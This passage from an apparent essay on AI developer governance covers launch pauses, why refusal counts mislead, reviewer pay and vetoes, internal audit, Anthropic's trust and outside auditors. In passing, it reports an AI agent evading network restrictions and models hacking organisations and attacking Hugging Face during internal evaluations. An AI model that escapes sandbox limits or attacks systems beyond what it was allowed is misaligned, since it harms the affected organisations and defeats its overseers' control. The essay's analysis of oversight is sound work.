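| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs and customer products | After the attack on Hugging Face |
| GPT-6 Astra | Parts of development; advanced cyber features for most users | Release of the rest of the model | Before any known harm from Astra |
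| OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Launches of other models | After an agent evaded network restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The October release | Internal testing not ruled out | Before release |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining until January | Sale of existing models | No incident prompted it, according to Amodei |

Even when developers stopped or delayed a model before it caused harm, they did so after incidents involving other models. Anthropic's delay in November, for example, followed its disclosure in July that its models had hacked three organisations. None of the cases shows how a developer would act on good evidence of a serious risk if there had been no recent accident in the industry.

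Cancelling a release may also fail to address the main source of recent incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that the incidents happened largely during internal evaluations, not customer use. OpenAI did not say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe everywhere but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use may be lower.

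In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been as a commercial product. OpenAI's two pauses are therefore more relevant to the risk from internal use than the cancelled release, because they also restricted research and testing.

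### Why the number of refusals misleads

A company may refuse more launches because it submits more dangerous models for review, rather than because it is stricter. In the following example, three hypothetical companies each submit 100 models, with risks spread evenly across the range shown.

| Company | Risk of submitted models | Approval threshold | Refusals | Expected harmful launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
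| Cedar | 0–2.5% | 2% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Elm | 0–10% | 5% | 50 | 1.25 |
| Hazel | 0–20% | 8% | 60 | 1.6 |

Hazel refuses three times as many models as Cedar but has the loosest standard of the three companies and causes twice as much expected harm. If the three were one company in successive years, its growing number of refusals would look like increasing caution even though its standards were falling.

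A strict review can also reduce the number of refusals, because product teams that expect one may fix a model before submitting it or abandon it early. Outsiders would then see few cancelled launches even though the company's reviewers had considerable influence.

OpenAI's record does not show which of these patterns applies. Between 3 September and 17 November it launched at least seven models and products, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and publicly cancelled one. Its refusal rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because the company may have rejected other versions privately or approved smaller updates with little publicity. An outsider would need a list of everything submitted for review, with each model's estimated risk and the reviewers' first recommendation.

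## Arrangements meant to keep the review independent, and how well they work

A full list of submissions would be of little use if executives who wanted a launch could edit it. Proposals to make the review more independent therefore concern who pays the reviewers, who can overrule them and who checks their work. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from banks and other industries, because AI developers have only recently begun to try them.

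### Reporting lines, pay and budgets

To keep product managers from controlling reviewers' pay and careers, a company can have a board committee appoint the head of safety review, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. In the three-level model of board, reviewer and product group, this removes the favours that the group could do for the reviewer without giving anything up. The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident wanted a similar separation at NASA.

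Directors work part-time and may accept the chief executive's opinion of the head of review. For this reason, companies often split the reporting line of their internal auditors, so that management handles daily matters and the board decides on pay and dismissal. Under this arrangement, a hostile executive could still obstruct safety reviewers' daily work, for instance by delaying access to a model.

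Share ownership makes it harder to separate employees' pay from launches. A reviewer with $5 million in company shares loses $100,000 if a delayed launch lowers the price by 2 per cent. If the company exchanges 80 per cent of those shares for a fund that invests in many industries, the loss falls to $20,000. Good candidates might refuse a job that excludes them from their colleagues' gains, but the company could offer them a higher salary that does not depend on launches.

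Anthropic's stock market listing makes this problem more urgent. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some reviewers may therefore have to keep most of their shares until May 2027, months after Anthropic plans to start training its next frontier model.

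Managers can also leave reviewers' powers intact but give them too few staff or too little computing power. A protected budget would prevent this if it grew with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team. For example, a board could reserve 2 per cent of each year's research computing and require its consent to any cut. Managers might respond by relabelling other work as safety review. An auditor could catch that, but could not tell from spending figures whether the reviewers were looking for the right dangers.

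### A veto, and the evidence from banks

A company could give its reviewers a qualified veto. Their refusal would stop a launch unless a named executive overruled it in writing and sent the reasons to the board before the launch. This would make it harder to overrule reviewers quietly and give them less reason to soften their advice.

Some of the best evidence for requiring a second approval comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), a study of about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers needed a risk manager's approval when an application's recorded data put it on the risky side of a threshold. Applicants just above and just below the threshold were very similar, so the extra approval should be the main difference between the two groups. The bank also moved the threshold during the study, which allowed a second comparison. Berg found that involving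 risk managers cut the default rate by more than half.

A second approval does not always help. At the New England bank that paid its officers by volume, branch managers also had to agree to each loan, and lending standards still fell. The second approver may need to come from outside the sales organisation, as the risk managers in Berg's study did, though a comparison of two banks can't establish this.

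A lower default rate also does not show how many sound borrowers the risk managers turned away. A veto at an AI developer could similarly keep useful products from the public. A qualified veto reduces this danger because an executive could overrule it. The executive would have to give a signed reason, and the company could publish the number of vetoes overruled each year without revealing technical secrets.

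*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) used an index to measure how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. The index covered, among other things, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored high before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

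Even if strong risk managers achieve nothing, banks that have them may lose less because careful banks are more likely to choose them. Suppose 50 careful banks lose 2 per cent of their loans and 50 bold ones lose 6 per cent, whatever their risk managers do. If 40 of the careful banks and 10 of the bold ones have strong risk managers, those 50 banks will lose 2.8 per cent on average and the others 5.2 per cent.

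Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each year's results with the previous year's index, which makes it less likely that losses caused the changes in risk management. A cautious culture could still have produced both the risk management and the results. Berg's study is stronger on this point because all its loans came from one bank. Together, the two studies are a fair argument for separate approval at an AI developer, but a bank learns within a few years which loans have failed, and its risk managers can adjust their standards.

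### Internal audit

A reviewer with secure pay and a veto may still use a poor test or ignore the company's own rules. Schuett proposes an internal audit team to detect such problems. The team would examine how reviewers reached their conclusion and report to the board, usually through its audit committee, but would not decide whether a model was safe. In companies with this arrangement, the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how reliable that information is.

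Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a developer follows its safety framework. They could also check whether anyone has left out an important test, or whether the people who built a model played down a bad result. At Birch, for example, an auditor could have compared January's counting rule with the one the reviewers finally used, then asked who wanted the change. Employees who fear retaliation could report to the auditors in confidence without taking sensitive information outside the company.

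Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these studies have the same weakness as the bank index. Schuett found no frontier developer with an internal audit function when he wrote, though he had only public information. Anthropic's accounts now fall under the rules for listed companies, but an audit of financial statements does not test a safety review.

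Internal audit would slow some launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He adds that haste can also be expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That argument works for errors that customers notice, but a company that misses a rare and dangerous ability in its model may not lose money for years.

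Schuett also doubts that many people are experts in both auditing and AI. He suggests training auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing. Because senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, he wants outsiders to check the company as well.

### Anthropic's Trust after the listing

Internal auditors achieve little if the directors do not want to hear from them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, kept its power over the board after the listing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, which The Tech Portal reports is four of the seven directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

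Public investors therefore cannot replace the board after a costly delay, no matter how many shares they buy. This blocks the kind of takeover that causes amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's theory.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them. These directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors are reportedly not allowed to do so in safety decisions.

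The Trust has not always filled all its board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one was vacant in early October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. If the other two shareholder-elected directors had supported him on a disputed launch, he could have prevailed against all three of the Trust's directors.

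Anthropic also has a board committee on safety and risk. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq allows because it classes Anthropic as a "controlled company".

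In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, the structure protects the board from outside investors but not from the insiders who gain most from the company's growth. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth roughly $20 billion. The structure relies on the founders to put safety first, which they may well do.

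thezvi also sees the Trust as a good corporate governance body rather than an AI safety body, although it does have a say over outside safety reviews. There is no publicly known case in which it removed a director over safety or stopped a launch, so nobody can yet say how it would act in a dispute.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public-benefit purpose, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. The warning gives directors some protection when they delay a product, because investors who have read it will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them, but it does not oblige directors to delay one. A critical L.A. Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), quotes another passage in which Anthropic offers no assurance that its efforts to reduce catastrophic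 risk will succeed. Such disclaimers are normal in a prospectus, as the commentary partly acknowledges.

Other parts of the filing give directors a reason to hurry. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. The Tech Portal reports that the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, or about $1.3 billion a week, roughly Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company could afford a short delay, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised another $81.3 billion. A long delay would make the remaining commitments much harder to meet.

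When most of the founders have left, their special voting share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. The Trust will probably become more powerful then, but that may be too late to affect decisions about the next few generations of models.

### Outside reviewers and who pays them

A developer can also ask outsiders to check its work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company followed its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A developer with lax rules could pass the first and fail the second. The paper cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and it notes that staff may tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

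An outside reviewer may still depend financially on the company it reviews. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 50 per cent, it costs the firm an expected $4 million. A falsely favourable report might have a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and if exposure would lose the firm $30 million in business, the expected cost is $1.5 million. The firm therefore has a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody at the developer asks it to be.

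| Arrangement | Expected cost of a critical report | Expected cost of a false favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the reviewer | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| The same, but re-checks expose 20% of false reports | $4 million | $6 million |
| An independent body assigns the reviewer for one fixed term | $0 | $1.5 million |

Either change makes honesty the better choice for the firm in this example. The Gujarat trial, which combined both, greatly reduced false reports. A fixed term works only if the reviewer does not expect other work from the developer afterwards.

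Large accounting firms depend less on any single client, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist firms such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge but no experience of compliance reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that a firm of each kind could work together on a review. It counts the specialists' existing relationships with developers as an advantage because the two sides have already dealt with security concerns. It also warns that a reviewer who sells the same company other services has a conflict of interest. There are few qualified specialists, so developers may struggle to find one with no such ties.

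Companies worry about leaks. One study cited in the paper counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can record which files a reviewer opens, let reviewers read the most sensitive documents only in a guarded room, and give each person access to only part of the material. These precautions reduce the risk, but a developer could use them to keep embarrassing evidence from the reviewer.

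A critical review may change little if the company can launch anyway. In the paper's "minimalist" version, a company that fails a review faces no delay. In the "comprehensive" version, it must delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. Even the comprehensive version recommends a review only every 12 months. At OpenAI's pace of launches in autumn 2026, an annual reviewer would have seen most new models only after release.

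*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to address this problem with additional reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and auditors' conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. The proposal covers models used inside the company, where many of the 2026 incidents began, and would let auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the developer's.

To reduce capture, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends a public-interest body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. It calls for research into other ways of paying auditors, but its main recommendations do not choose one.

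The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out a major deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A favourable audit today is therefore much less reliable if the company is dishonest.

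### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator who is present every day can notice a cancelled test or a hurried meeting that would not appear in a yearly summary, and so depends less on what the product team chooses to report, provided that the evaluator can read internal messages and talk to staff freely. In November researchers criticised OpenAI's limits on these kinds of access for its first embedded assessors.

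Evaluators who work in the same office as the staff they assess may come to adopt their views, as in Kwak's account of bank regulators. The evaluators' employers could rotate them between developers, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. Allowing evaluators to publish disagreements without the developer's consent would also help.

According to thezvi, Anthropic keeps the promise on evaluators in its prospectus but treats the rest of Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development as something the whole industry must do together. Evaluators can report that a launch looks rushed, but none at either company is known to have the power to stop one. It is also too early to tell whether OpenAI's programme changes any decisions.

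### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes most safety reviewers. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly inform their directors about the reports it receives.

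This protection lowers the personal risk of speaking up, but it does not help if reviewers share the product team's view. It also may not extend to embedded evaluators, because another organisation employs them. No public court decision has addressed how it applies to a reviewer who objects to a launch.

Schuett noted that the European Union's AI Act contains no rules on internal audit. The EU's 2025 code of practice partly fills this gap for developers that sign it. Signatories promise to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking severe risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. The code also recommends incentives and independence that encourage unbiased risk assessment. A company could formally meet much of this by naming an auditor loyal to the chief executive. The EU's regulators can ask for evidence, but their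 power to fine these developers dates only from August 2026.

Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025 but joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to news reports at the time. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Directors and journalists can still ask companies about these specific promises, but a company can meet the audit requirement by choosing a lenient auditor.

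Illinois will go further and require annual audits from 2028. Developers will then be unable to skip an audit in a year when they expect a bad result. Auditors will still have a reason to please the developers who pay them, unless regulators also control how developers choose and replace auditors. Until the first reports appear, nobody can know whether mandatory audits will be stricter than voluntary ones.
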